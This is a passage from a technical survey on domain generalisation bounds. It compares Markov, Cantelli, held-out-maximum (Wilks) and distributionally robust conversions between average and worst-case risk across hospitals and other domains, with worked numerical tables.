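2. With confidence 1−2δ we have μ ≤ A, and therefore σ² ≤ A as well.
3. Putting A in place of both μ and σ² in Cantelli's inequality gives the theorem. The two ways to fail have probabilities of at most 2δ and κ, which add up to at most 2δ + κ.

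The last A belongs under the root because the proof bounds the variance, not the standard deviation. The formula would be false if A were outside it. For example, a predictor with error 0.4 at one hospital in eight and no errors elsewhere has an average error of 0.05. At κ = 0.1, the false formula would give a bound of 0.05 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.20, but 12.5% of hospitals exceed that, which is more than the 10% allowed.

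Li and colleagues' printed proof contains a harmless slip. It first equates σ² with the variance of the mean risk over n domains, which is n times smaller, but the next line uses the correct expression. The proof also gives a nested guarantee, which is stronger than the joint guarantee stated in the theorem. The event μ ≤ A depends only on the training data, so with confidence 1−2δ over the training draw, the bound holds on all but a fraction κ of future domains.

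However, the theorem never improves on Markov's inequality. Let z = A(1−κ)/κ. Markov's bound is A/κ = A + z, and the theorem's bound, which holds with the same confidence, is A + √z. If z is less than 1, then √z is at least z, so the theorem's bound is at least as high as Markov's. If z is 1 or more, the theorem's bound is at least 1 and therefore vacuous.

Keeping the μ² term that the first step of the proof drops would sharpen the variance estimate to σ² ≤ μ(1−μ), but this would not help. The bound would still depend only on μ and κ, and no such bound can be below Markov's. The theorem in effect uses the largest variance that the average allows, which occurs when the predictor has error 0 or 1 on every domain. With μ = 0.05, it takes σ to be 0.22, and the bound is the same for a predictor with the same average whose errors vary much less.

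Li and colleagues also concluded from the theorem that the same strength of regularisation minimises both bounds. The 2024 revision by Gouk and colleagues leaves the theorem out.

### The conversions in numbers

The table compares the conversions for a predictor with μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.05, assuming both are known exactly. The last row adds the assumption that the risk distribution is normal, which gives a bound of μ + 1.28σ at κ = 0.1 and μ + 2.33σ at κ = 0.01.

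| Conversion | Required knowledge | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.05 | κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | μ | 0.50 | vacuous | vacuous |
| 2022 theorem | μ | 0.72 | vacuous | vacuous |
| Cantelli | μ and σ | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Normal distribution | μ, σ and the shape | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

At κ = 0.1, knowing σ reduces the bound from 0.50 to 0.20, and also knowing the shape of the distribution reduces it to 0.11. At κ = 0.01, the average alone gives no useful bound, and Cantelli's bound is more than three times the bound for a normal distribution.

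A predictor can reach Cantelli's figure of 0.55. One with error 0.045 at 99% of hospitals and 0.547 at the remaining 1% has this mean and standard deviation. Someone who uses the normal figure of 0.17 instead assumes that the predictor is not like this, and μ and σ provide no evidence for that assumption.

The normal assumption can't be quite right here either, because it would give 16% of hospitals a negative error. An exponential distribution can have the same mean and standard deviation, but it has no negative values and a longer upper tail. It would give bounds of 0.12 at κ = 0.1 and 0.23 at κ = 0.01. The choice between these two plausible shapes therefore hardly affects the bound for the worst tenth of hospitals but changes it a good deal for the worst hundredth.

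### The cost of estimating μ and σ

In practice, a developer knows neither number and has to put an upper limit on each. The limit on μ alone can be too high to be useful. With fewer than about 2,400 training domains, the Rademacher bound of Li and colleagues is above 0.1 at δ = 0.01 even if the training loss and the complexity are both zero, so Markov's bound at κ = 0.1 is vacuous. For the 2022 theorem, the threshold is about 2,800 domains.

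Held-out domains are cheaper. If the measured mean is 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality puts the upper limit on μ below 0.1, with 95% confidence, once there are about 600 held-out domains. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that can be tighter when the numbers vary little. With probability at least 1−δ, the true mean of k independent numbers between 0 and 1 exceeds the measured mean by at most

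√(2V ln(2/δ)/k) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(k−1)),

where V is their sample variance. If the measured standard deviation is also 0.05, about 210 held-out domains are enough. Even then, Markov's bound at κ = 0.1 is only just below 1.

For the standard deviation, Maurer and Pontil proved that with probability at least 1−δ,

σ ≤ measured standard deviation + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(k−1)).

At 95% confidence, the second term is 0.32 for 59 domains. With 24 domains or fewer it exceeds 0.5, which makes the limit on σ useless, because the standard deviation of a quantity between 0 and 1 is never more than 0.5. Cantelli's inequality then multiplies the term by 3 at κ = 0.1 and by almost 10 at κ = 0.01. For the 48 test cameras of iWildCam, the term is 0.36, which comes to more than 1 when multiplied by 3, so the bound at κ = 0.1 is vacuous whatever the measured errors are. A developer would need about 2,400 held-out domains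 for the term to add only 0.15 to the bound at κ = 0.1.

The term is large because a small sample can miss the domains that make σ large. Suppose a predictor has error 1 at 2% of cameras and no errors at the rest, so σ is 0.14. A test on 48 cameras would miss all the bad ones 38% of the time. The measured mean and standard deviation would then both be zero, and putting them straight into Cantelli's formula would imply zero error on nearly every camera.

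There is a cheaper way to use estimates, but it gives a weaker kind of guarantee. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, start from a result that Saw and co-workers published in 1984. Take the measured mean and standard deviation of k domains, provided their risks are not all equal. The probability that the next domain's risk lies λ or more standard deviations from the mean is at most

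(1/(k+1)) · ⌊(k+1)(k² − 1 + kλ²)/(k²λ²)⌋,

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The proof relies on counting. Among k + 1 numbers, only so many can lie far from their common mean, measured in their common standard deviation, and the new domain is no more likely than any other to be one of them.

With 59 hospitals, and a mean and standard deviation of 0.05 each, the formula gives a probability of 10% at λ = 3.17, so the next hospital's error exceeds 0.21 with probability at most 10%. That threshold is almost as low as the 0.20 that Cantelli's inequality gives with an exact σ, because the 10% is a joint probability over the choice of the 59 hospitals and the next one. After an unlucky choice of the 59, the real failure rate can be well above 10%. A developer who will test one predictor once and then install it widely needs Maurer and Pontil's extra term, which protects against an unlucky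 choice.

The formula of Saw and co-workers never falls below 1/(k+1), however large λ is, because the new domain could always be the most extreme one.

### The average as a bridge

The average risk can also connect the training domains to the test domains, where the predictor will be used. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* calls the average a "natural bridge" between the two. Let T be the mean true risk over the training domains and T′ the mean over the test domains. If T and T′ differ by at least ε, then for any λ between 0 and 1, either T differs from the average risk by at least λε, or T′ differs from it by at least (1−λ)ε. The probability that T and T′ differ by at least ε is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of these two events.

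On the test side, training plays no part, because the predictor is already fixed when the test domains arrive. For losses between 0 and 1, the probability that T′ differs from the average by ε or more is at most

√(I/2)/ε,

where I is the mutual information between an example and its domain. For a probability of 10% at ε = 0.2, I must be at most 0.0008. By comparison, a photograph that reveals which of two equally likely cameras took it has I = 0.69. The bound is therefore informative only if the domains are almost indistinguishable. One remedy in the paper is to train the network so that its internal representation of an image contains little information about the camera, although the term for the test domains cannot be measured during training.

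The training side also depends on how much the risk varies between domains. Its bound includes the mean absolute difference between a domain's risk and the average, divided by the permitted gap. For B this difference is 0.25, so the bound is vacuous for any gap up to 0.25. To bring this term down to 10%, the permitted gap must be ten times the mean difference, while three standard deviations are enough for Cantelli's inequality. Both halves of the argument apply to any predictor with bounded loss, but they use the spread less efficiently than Cantelli's inequality does. They require only that the test domains be independent of the training domains, so the domains within each set may be related, as hospitals in one chain are.

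### The highest error on held-out domains

A developer with held-out domains can use the highest risk among them instead of μ and σ. With 95% confidence, the share of all domains with a higher risk than the worst of k held-out domains is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k), as derived in the previous section. This bound is 5% for 59 held-out domains, but 53% for four.

Another bound treats the held-out domains and the new domain as random together. By symmetry, each of the k held-out risks and the risk on the new domain is equally likely to be the highest, so the new domain's risk exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/(k+1). This is 1.7% for 59 domains and 20% for four. The 1.7% is consistent with the 5% limit because the probability depends on which 59 hospitals are held out. It averages at most 1.7% over repeated tests with fresh sets of hospitals, and it is at most 5% for 95% of those sets.

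In nuclear engineering, the same calculation is called Wilks' formula. Engineers simulate a reactor accident 59 times with random inputs and take the most severe result as a limit that covers 95% of cases with 95% confidence. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) cautions that this limit tends to be far too high. In a test on a standard normal distribution, where the true 95th percentile is 1.645, the limit was 2.313, about 41% higher. An overestimate is expected because, on average, only 1.7% of cases exceed the highest of 59 results.

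The excess is small compared with that of the other conversions. For the exponential distribution with mean 0.05, the true 95th percentile is 0.15 and the highest of 59 held-out risks averages 0.23. Cantelli's bound at κ = 0.05 is 0.27 even with σ known exactly. So in this case the highest held-out risk usually gives a tighter upper bound than Cantelli's inequality, and the developer does not need to estimate a standard deviation.

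When the bound is the highest error among the held-out hospitals, one outlier can determine it. The article *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* discusses when analysts should use a rank other than the most extreme. The second-highest error among 93 held-out hospitals gives the same guarantee as the highest among 59, so a developer can allow for one outlier by testing on 34 more hospitals.

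### Conditions for the held-out test

The joint version requires the domains to be exchangeable, which means that swapping the new hospital with any of the held-out ones would not change the probabilities. This is slightly weaker than independence. For example, hospitals picked at random from a fixed list without repeats are exchangeable but not independent. The 95% statement, as derived, assumes independent draws. Neither version applies if the test hospitals volunteered and the predictor is then used at hospitals that did not.

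The predictor must also be fixed before the test. If a developer tries 20 predictors on the same 59 hospitals and keeps the one with the lowest maximum error, that maximum may be low by luck. Dividing the 5% chance of a misleading test among the 20 candidates corrects for this, but the share of hospitals that may have a higher error then rises from 5% to 9.7%.

Finally, the test assumes that the developer knows the true error on each held-out domain. With only m patients from each hospital, the measured errors are noisy, and the highest true error may be above the highest measured one. Hoeffding's inequality has to be applied only once, to the hospital with the highest true error, because which hospital that is does not depend on the patients sampled. With probability at least 1−δ, the highest true error exceeds the highest measured error by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). At δ = 0.05, this is 0.12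 for 100 patients per hospital and 0.04 for 1,000. The total confidence falls from 95% to 90%, because the sample of hospitals and the sample of patients can each be unrepresentative, with probability at most 5%.

Results on the PACS benchmark show how far standard practice is from meeting these conditions. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on three of its four styles at a time and tested each on the remaining one. With one set of image features, the errors were 0.03 on photographs, 0.12 on paintings, 0.32 on cartoons and 0.55 on sketches. These errors give no bound for other styles, because each belongs to a different classifier and researchers chose the four styles by hand. Even if they were the errors of one predictor on four random styles, more than half of all styles could still have higher error than sketches.

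### Rare domains and repeated deployment

None of these conversions bounds the worst domain. As κ approaches zero, Markov's bound grows without limit, and so does Cantelli's if σ is above zero. The held-out test cannot rule out that some domain it did not include has an error above the bound.

Suppose a predictor has error 0.05 at every hospital except one in a thousand, where it has error 1. Its mean error is 0.051, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Cantelli's bound at κ = 0.1 is 0.14, which holds for 99.9% of hospitals but not for the rest, where the error is 1. The bound reaches 1 only when κ falls to 0.001, the share of hospitals where the predictor fails. A bound on every domain requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how much domains can differ.

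Rare domains matter more when a developer installs the same predictor in many hospitals. If the risk exceeds the bound on a fraction κ of domains, the chance that it does so in at least one of N new hospitals is at most Nκ, even if the hospitals are related. If they are independent, the chance is slightly lower, for example 9.6% instead of 10% for ten hospitals at 1% each. To guarantee that the chance of any failure is at most κ, whether or not the hospitals are related, the bound must fail on no more than a fraction κ/N of domains.

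The sampling confidence does not need to be divided by N, because the 2δ in the 2022 theorem is the chance that A fails to bound the average, and all N hospitals share the same A. If each hospital is allowed a κ/N chance of failure, the bound holds at all N with confidence at least 1−(2δ+κ).

The table shows the results for the predictor with μ = σ = 0.05 when the chance of any failure must be at most 10%.

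| New hospitals (N) | Allowance for each | Cantelli | Normal distribution | Held-out hospitals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.55 | 0.17 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.1% | vacuous | 0.20 | 900 |

Cantelli's bound is vacuous for more than 36 hospitals, and Markov's for more than one. The normal bound barely rises as hospitals are added, but it depends on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, where almost no one has data. For 100 hospitals, assuming an exponential distribution instead would raise the bound from 0.20 to 0.35.

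The last column applies the symmetry argument to all N new hospitals at once. The highest of the k + N risks belongs to one of the new hospitals with probability at most N/(k+N), which is 10% when k = 9N. So for the highest held-out error to bound the error at every new hospital with a joint probability of 90%, a developer has to test the predictor at nine times as many hospitals as will use it, or nineteen times as many for 95%. This is rarely practical, and a developer who could do it might test the predictor at each new hospital first instead.

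Dividing by N is necessary only if even one failure is unacceptable. If a developer can accept some failures and repair them, the allowance can stay at 10% for each hospital, and Cantelli's bound stays at 0.20 however many hospitals there are.

Extrapolation is the remaining way to estimate failures rarer than those in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to queries to a language model, not to domains. Each query has its own probability p of eliciting a harmful answer, which corresponds to a domain's risk, and the aim is to predict the highest p among far more queries than the test contains. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples, suggests that far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight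 line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. From 900 queries, they predicted the highest probability among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their forecasts of misuse. Across all their test sizes the figure was 72%, and 34% of forecasts were too low. The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and it produces a forecast, not a guarantee. It also needs a test large enough for the ten highest scores to lie in the tail, whereas with 48 test cameras the ten highest errors would be the worst fifth of the sample.

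## When an average-case bound covers every domain

A predictor with an average error of 0.05 can fail completely at one hospital in a thousand. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how much hospitals can differ. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu make no such assumption, but they note that most earlier theory restricts the difference between observed and unseen domains. Under several such restrictions, the average risk μ gives a bound on the risk of every domain.

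### Equal risk on every domain

If a predictor has the same risk on every domain, its average risk equals its worst-case risk. An average-case bound for a class of such predictors is therefore also a worst-case bound. Li and colleagues note that σ is zero for these predictors, so Cantelli's inequality adds nothing to the average, whatever κ is.

Equal risk differs from the condition that invariant risk minimisation imposes, which requires the same classifier to be optimal in every domain. A predictor with error 0.3 on every domain has equal risk even if each domain has a better predictor. Conversely, a predictor can be optimal in every domain and still have unequal risk. Suppose a diagnostic rule is the best available at every hospital, and it misdiagnoses 2% of patients with typical symptoms and 30% of those with unusual ones. Its error is 0.034 at a hospital where 5% of patients have unusual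 symptoms and 0.16 at one where half of them do.

### A smallest probability for each domain

Suppose there are finitely many domains and Q gives each a probability of at least p. The worst domain alone contributes at least p times its risk to the average, so

worst-case risk ≤ μ/p.

The bound is Markov's inequality with p in place of κ, and it equals 0.30 when μ = 0.03 and p = 0.1. Any bound that holds on all but a fraction κ of domains holds on every domain when κ is below p, because a single exception would have probability at least p. Cantelli's inequality, for example, gives a worst-case bound of μ + σ√((1−p)/p).

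The held-out test also becomes a worst-case test if every hospital has at least a 5% chance of being picked in each draw. The chance that 59 random draws miss the worst hospital is then at most 4.9%, so the highest error in the test bounds the error at every hospital with 95% confidence.

The weakness of this assumption is that it allows at most 1/p domains. For 200 equally likely hospitals, p is 0.005, so μ/p is vacuous unless the average error is below 0.5%. In the bird photographs of Sagawa and colleagues, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so an average error of 0.5% on those data would guarantee only that the error on this group is at most 43%. The bound also does not cover a hospital that opens after the list is made.

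### A limit on density ratios

Gouk and colleagues study domains in which no input is more than ρ times as likely on one domain as on another. They also assume covariate shift, so an input has the same expected loss L(x) wherever it occurs. For any two domains e and e′ with input probabilities p_e(x) and p_e′(x),

R_e(f) = Σ p_e(x) L(x) ≤ ρ Σ p_e′(x) L(x) = ρ R_e′(f).

Averaging the right-hand side over e′ gives

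worst-case risk ≤ ρμ.

When ρ = 2, an average error of 0.03 therefore guarantees an error of at most 0.06 on every domain. The same argument applied to 1 − L(x) shows that the worst-case risk is also at most 1 − (1−μ)/ρ. This second bound is lower than ρμ when μ is above 1/(1+ρ), and it stays below 1 whenever μ does. At μ = 0.4 and ρ = 2, it gives 0.70, while ρμ gives 0.80.

The inequality also works from the error on a single domain instead of an average. If the error at one hospital is 0.03, the error at every other hospital is at most 0.06. Accordingly, Gouk and colleagues' bound on the excess risk of ERM has no term that depends on the number of domains alone. It is 2ρ times the complexity on all mn examples, plus (ρ−1) times the expected training loss. If the training loss is zero, enough data from a single domain makes the bound small. If noisy labels keep the training loss at 0.1 and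 ρ is 2, the bound never falls below 0.1, however much data there is.

Dwork, Hu and Shao give a similar example in which each domain's density lies between γ and 1/γ times a reference density, so ρ is 1/γ². At γ = 0.9, ρ is 1.23, and a predictor with error below 0.24 at one hospital has error below 0.30 at all of them. With a threshold of 0.3 and a margin of 0.06, no predictor can then pass by the full margin at one hospital and fail at another, so the domain shattering dimension is at most 1.

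Realistic inputs rarely satisfy this assumption. If one hospital treats only adults and another treats children, ρ is infinite. Small differences also multiply. If a record has 100 independent entries, and each entry has a value that is 5% more likely at one hospital than at another, a record with all 100 of those values is about 130 times as likely at the first hospital.

### A limit on distance

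Another assumption in Gouk and colleagues' work is that any two domains lie within a distance s of each other. They measure distance by the largest difference in expected value over a family of functions. If the family includes the loss of every predictor in the class, no predictor's risk can differ by more than s between two domains. Then R_e(f) ≤ R_e′(f) + s, and averaging over e′ gives

worst-case risk ≤ μ + s.

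With μ = 0.03 and s = 0.05, the bound is 0.08. The corresponding bound from training data, with sampling confidence 1 − δ, is

R̂(f) + 2 Rad_mn + s + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)).

Gouk and colleagues state the bound for the average risk, but it holds for every domain, because each domain is within s of every training domain. For the same reason, the proof needs no deviation term for the random sampling of domains, which their faulty bound for general covariate shift does need. With five domains of 10,000 examples each and δ = 0.01, the last term of the bound is only 0.02.

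Domains that mix the same components in different proportions, such as hospitals that serve the same demographic groups, can have a small s. The total variation distance between two such domains, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, is at most half the sum of the absolute differences in their proportions. If there are two groups and the share of the first is always between 40% and 60%, s is at most 0.2 for any predictor. For a predictor with errors of 0.02 and 0.12 on the two groups, the errors at any two hospitals differ by at most 0.02. If the shares can take any value, the limit on s that holds for every predictor is 1, so the bound is vacuous.

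Symmetry can also make s small. If domains differ by a transformation, such as moving an object within the picture, and the transformation changes the expected loss of every predictor in the class by at most ε, then s is at most ε. Gouk and colleagues illustrated this with handwritten digits on a larger canvas, where each of the 1,369 possible positions was a domain. Each position also had its own rotation, which they applied to a fixed share of its images. They compared a convolutional network whose output does not depend on the digit's position with a fully connected network without this property. When few images were rotated, the convolutional network needed very few training positions to approach its lowest error. It needed more positions as the share of rotated images grew, and the fully connected network learned much more slowly whatever the share. These results support the role of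 symmetry, but they don't test the worst-case bound because the experiment measured average risk.

Gouk and colleagues warn that one cannot claim this guarantee after using the training data to pick out the invariant predictors in a class. If a predictor is chosen because its error hardly varied across five hospitals, its error may still vary a good deal across others.

The table compares the bounds at three levels of average risk.

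| Assumption | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.05 | μ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal risk | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Smallest probability p = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | vacuous |
| Density ratio at most ρ = 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Distance at most s = 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A limit on density ratios is most useful for accurate predictors, because the bound shrinks in proportion to the average risk μ. The bound from a limit on distance is at least s, even when μ is zero.

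We can also assume both that hospitals fall into types, each with probability at least p, and that risk differs by at most s between hospitals of the same type. If the worst hospital has risk W, every hospital of its type has risk at least W − s. Hence μ ≥ p(W − s), so W ≤ μ/p + s. With μ = 0.03, p = 0.2 and s = 0.05, the worst hospital's risk is at most 0.20. This bound depends on the number of types but not on the number of hospitals.

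### When the mix of domains changes

A developer may worry less about a single hospital than about a change in the mix of hospitals. Suppose 10% of the hospitals in Q are rural clinics, and a health service installs the predictor only in rural clinics. This multiplies each clinic's probability by ten.

Let w(e) be the factor by which a change multiplies the probability of domain e. The factors have mean 1 under Q, and the new average risk is E[w(e) R_e(f)]. If no factor exceeds 1/κ, then for every t ≥ 0,

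E[w(e) R_e(f)] = t + E[w(e)(R_e(f) − t)] ≤ t + E[max(R_e(f) − t, 0)]/κ.

The right-hand side leaves out the domains with risk below t, whose contribution is negative, and gives every other domain the largest factor allowed. Its lowest value over t is the tail average, the average risk over the worst fraction κ of domains, so the new average cannot exceed this. A change that multiplies the probability of the worst fraction κ by 1/κ and drops all other domains gives exactly the tail average, so the largest possible new average equals the lowest value of the right-hand side. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this equality a standard duality relationship.

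Setting t = 0 shows that the tail average is at most μ/κ, but it can be much lower. Hospital predictor D has error 0.1 at 95% of hospitals and error 1 at the rest, so its average error is 0.145. At κ = 0.1, μ/κ is 1.45, which is vacuous, but D's tail average is 0.55. The average error over the rural clinics, or any other group that makes up at least 10% of hospitals, is therefore at most 0.55.

The average error rises less when only part of the probability moves. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) considers changes that preserve at least a fraction 1 − ε of every original probability and move the rest under the same cap. The highest possible new average error is then (1 − ε) times the old average plus ε times the tail average. For the predictor above, moving 20% of the probability raises the average error to at most 0.23.

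Moving all the probability to a single domain of probability p multiplies that domain's probability by 1/p. If every domain has probability at least p, the worst-case risk is therefore at most the tail average at κ = p. *DORO* (2021) uses this inequality for groups within a dataset.

### Why this is the same calculation as Cantelli's

Instead of capping every factor, we can limit their spread. The chi-square divergence of the new mix from Q is r = E[(w(e) − 1)²]. (Levy and colleagues include a factor of one half, so their figure is r/2.) Concentrating evenly on half of the domains gives r = 1. Since w(e) − 1 has mean zero, subtracting μ from the risk changes nothing, and

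new average − μ = E[(w(e) − 1)(R_e(f) − μ)] ≤ σ√r.

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the mean of a product by the sizes of its factors. With μ = σ = 0.05 and r = 1, the new average is at most 0.10.

Now suppose again that no factor exceeds 1/κ. Then E[w²] is at most E[w]/κ, which is 1/κ, and r is at most 1/κ − 1 = (1−κ)/κ. Substituting this value gives

new average ≤ μ + σ√((1−κ)/κ),

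which is Cantelli's expression. A quantile never exceeds the tail average at the same level, as *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014) notes in a proof about related bounds. We therefore have a chain: the level that all but a fraction κ of domains stay under is at most the tail average, which is at most the highest average within divergence r, which is at most Cantelli's expression.

Converting an average into a bound on most domains uses the same algebra as distributionally robust optimisation over a set of distributions that includes every shift concentrating on a fraction κ of the domains. Cantelli's figure of 0.20, for μ = σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.1, therefore limits the mean error over the worst tenth of hospitals as well as the error that separates them from the rest, which was its use in the previous section.

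The table gives each link of the chain for an exponential risk distribution with mean and standard deviation 0.05.

| Quantity | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile risk | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Tail average | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Highest average within divergence r | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Cantelli's expression | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Almost all the slack at κ = 0.01 comes from the last step. The change that would raise the average by σ√r multiplies each probability by 1 + √r(R_e(f) − μ)/σ, and for large r this factor is negative on the domains where R_e(f) is lowest. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) similarly shows that the highest average is close to the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and equal to it in some cases. For the exponential distribution, the two are equal only up to r = 1.

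Methods in distributionally robust optimisation usually reweight examples, not domains. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), for instance, describes the tail average as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of a given size. The bounds then cover any large enough group of patients, whether or not they share a hospital, but are more pessimistic. With the 0/1 loss, the tail average over examples is min(μ/κ, 1), so it does not improve on Markov's inequality. The variance of the loss is μ(1−μ), so the chi-square bound becomes μ + √(rμ(1−μ)).

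Wang and colleagues make an assumption of this type. Their constant C limits the mean squared density ratio between a domain and the mixture of all domains, so r is at most C − 1. They use it to bound the average risk, but it also limits the risk on every domain they allow to μ + √((C−1)μ(1−μ)). For μ = 0.03 and C = 2, this limit is 0.20, compared with 0.06 for a density ratio of at most 2. It is higher because the assumption is weaker. With C = 2, a type of patient who makes up 0.1% of the mixture could be 30 times as common at one hospital.

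### Assuming a limit on extra variation

A developer who sees little variation across the observed domains might hope for little variation in other domains. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) states this hope as an assumption about features, the numbers a network computes from its input.

The variation of a feature is the largest distance between its distributions on any two domains, comparing only examples with the same label. Its informativeness measures how far apart its distributions are for different labels, using the domain where they are closest. An expansion function g limits how much variation can grow:

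variation over all domains ≤ g(variation over observed domains).

If a feature above some minimum level of informativeness has variation v over the observed domains, its variation over all domains must be at most g(v). The function g must be increasing, with g(v) at least v and tending to zero as v does. If g(v) = 3v, a feature with variation 0.02 over the observed domains has variation of at most 0.06 over all domains.

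For a linear classifier on top of the features, Ye and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk over all domains exceeds the worst observed risk by at most a constant times g(V), where g is the expansion function and V is the largest variation of any weighted combination of the features, with the weights scaled to a fixed length. They also construct problems where the excess is at least proportional to g(V), so a steep g can reflect a problem that is actually hard. For general classifiers, the bound raises g(V) to the power a²/(a+d)², where d is the number of features and a describes how quickly the features' distributions thin out. If g(V) = 0.06, this term is 0.49 when d = a and 0.97 when d = 9a, before multiplying by a constant. The general bound is informative only if a is large compared with d, as it can be for normal distributions.

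Some problems have no expansion function. Suppose that in the observed domains every image with label 0 has a red background and every image with label 1 has a blue background, while in the unseen domains the colours are reversed. Colour is informative and has zero variation over the observed domains but not over all domains, so g(0) would have to be positive, whereas the definition requires g(0) = 0.

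On Office-Home, a benchmark with four image styles, Ye and colleagues measured about two million features from thousands of trained networks. Some uninformative features hardly varied over the observed domains but varied widely over all four. No expansion function could therefore cover the full set of features, but one existed for the features with informativeness of at least 0.15. The finding covers only these four domains, and a fifth could require a steeper function.

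In practice g is unknown, but Ye and colleagues still used the theory to choose between trained networks. They scored each network by its validation accuracy minus a multiple of its variation. Compared with choosing by validation accuracy alone, this raised mean accuracy on unseen domains by 1.7 percentage points on PACS, 1.0 on Office-Home and 0.6 on VLCS.

### From the worst case to the average

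Converting a worst-case bound into an average-case bound requires no assumption about how domains differ, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The worst-case bound applies to the average risk under every meta-distribution over the same set of domains, so it still holds if the mix of hospitals changes.

But the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk can be far from the best on average. Suppose one predictor has error 0.3 at every hospital, and another has error 0.31 at one hospital in a thousand and no errors elsewhere. The first has the lower worst-case risk, but its average error is about a thousand times as high as the second's.

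The assumptions that convert averages into worst-case bounds also limit this loss. Let f_w have the lowest worst-case risk in a class and f_a the lowest average risk. If no predictor's risk differs by more than s between domains, then

average risk of f_w ≤ worst-case risk of f_w ≤ worst-case risk of f_a ≤ average risk of f_a + s.

The average risk of the min-max choice f_w is therefore at most s above that of f_a, and the worst-case risk of f_a is at most s above that of f_w. If the density ratio is at most ρ, each choice is within a factor ρ of the best risk on the other measure. If the smallest probability is p, the factor is 1/p. When domains are similar, choosing one objective over the other makes little difference to either risk.

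### What data can check

Data can refute most structural assumptions about domains but cannot confirm them. This is more accurate than Eastwood and colleagues' description of such assumptions as "difficult to justify and impossible to test". For example, two hospitals with clearly different error rates disprove the assumption of equal risk. But even if 59 randomly sampled hospitals all have exactly the same error, up to 5% of hospitals could still have a different one, at 95% confidence. The largest difference in error between sampled hospitals is also only a lower limit on s.

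A developer can test a limit ρ on density ratios by training a classifier to tell which of two hospitals a record came from. With equal numbers of records from each, no classifier can be right more than ρ/(1+ρ) of the time, which is two thirds for ρ = 2. An accuracy of 80% would show that ρ is at least 4 and that the total variation distance is at least 0.6. For camera traps, a classifier may be able to identify the camera from the background almost every time, which would make both limits useless. A low accuracy doesn't establish that ρ is small, because a patient type that occurs at only one hospital makes ρ infinite even if it is too rare to help the classifier.

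A developer who draws hospitals at random from a complete list knows the smallest probability, p, by design. A developer with a list of planned installations can also estimate how far the probabilities will shift by comparing the planned hospitals with the sampled ones on recorded traits, such as size or location, though unrecorded traits may shift by more.

None of these checks on sampled hospitals applies to a rural clinic outside Q. The bounds ρμ and μ + s would still cover the clinic if it satisfied the same limits relative to the sampled hospitals. Unlabelled records from the clinic are enough to look for a violation of the limit on density ratios, but checking that records relate to diagnoses as they do at the sampled hospitals requires labelled cases.

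## Whether training for one objective achieves the other

The choice of objective hardly matters if every predictor has similar risk across domains, but it is rarely possible to establish this from data. In 2022, Li and colleagues argued that pursuing one objective also helps achieve the other, even without this assumption. Their worst-case bound is A + √(A(1−κ)/κ), where A is their bound on the average risk. This bound increases with A, so the regularisation strength that minimises one bound also minimises the other. They concluded that a developer can tune a predictor for average accuracy on held-out domains and expect good worst-case accuracy too.

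### Tuning regularisation once for both

Li and colleagues tested the idea with linear classifiers on six image benchmarks. The classifiers used raw pixels for the rotated-digits benchmark and features from a fixed pretrained network for the other five. The researchers tried 21 regularisation strengths, spanning a factor of about a million, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. They held out each domain in turn and recorded the average and lowest accuracy across the held-out domains. The strength that maximised the lowest accuracy was very close to the one that maximised the average.

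Their results for single domains are less consistent. On PACS, tuning on held-out domains gave an average accuracy of 74.3%, with 97.1% on photographs, 87.7% on paintings, 67.6% on cartoons and 44.6% on sketches. Tuning on held-out examples from the training domains gave an average of 70.6%, with 44.5% on sketches. Tuning on held-out domains therefore raised the average by 3.7 percentage points, but raised accuracy on sketches, the worst domain, by only 0.1 points. With features from a smaller network, it raised the average from 71.6% to 73.0% but lowered accuracy on sketches from 46.4% to 44.1%.

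Li and colleagues' tables allow 11 such comparisons between the two tuning rules. In seven, the rule with the higher average accuracy also has the higher worst-domain accuracy. In three it has the lower worst-domain accuracy, and the remaining comparison is a tie. Two of the three reversals are only 0.2 points. Tuning for the average is therefore a decent rule of thumb for these classifiers.

The argument from the bounds does not explain this agreement, because two bounds can have the same minimiser when the true risks do not. Suppose strong regularisation leads to hospital predictor A, with an average risk of 0.30, and weak regularisation leads to B, with 0.25. At κ = 0.5, the formula gives a worst-case bound of 0.85 for A and 0.75 for B. Both bounds are correct, but B has the lower bound and the higher worst-case risk. Any bound that depends only on the average and increases with it would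 also rank B first. Cantelli's inequality gives the right order here because it also uses the standard deviation.

### When the worst group is in the training data

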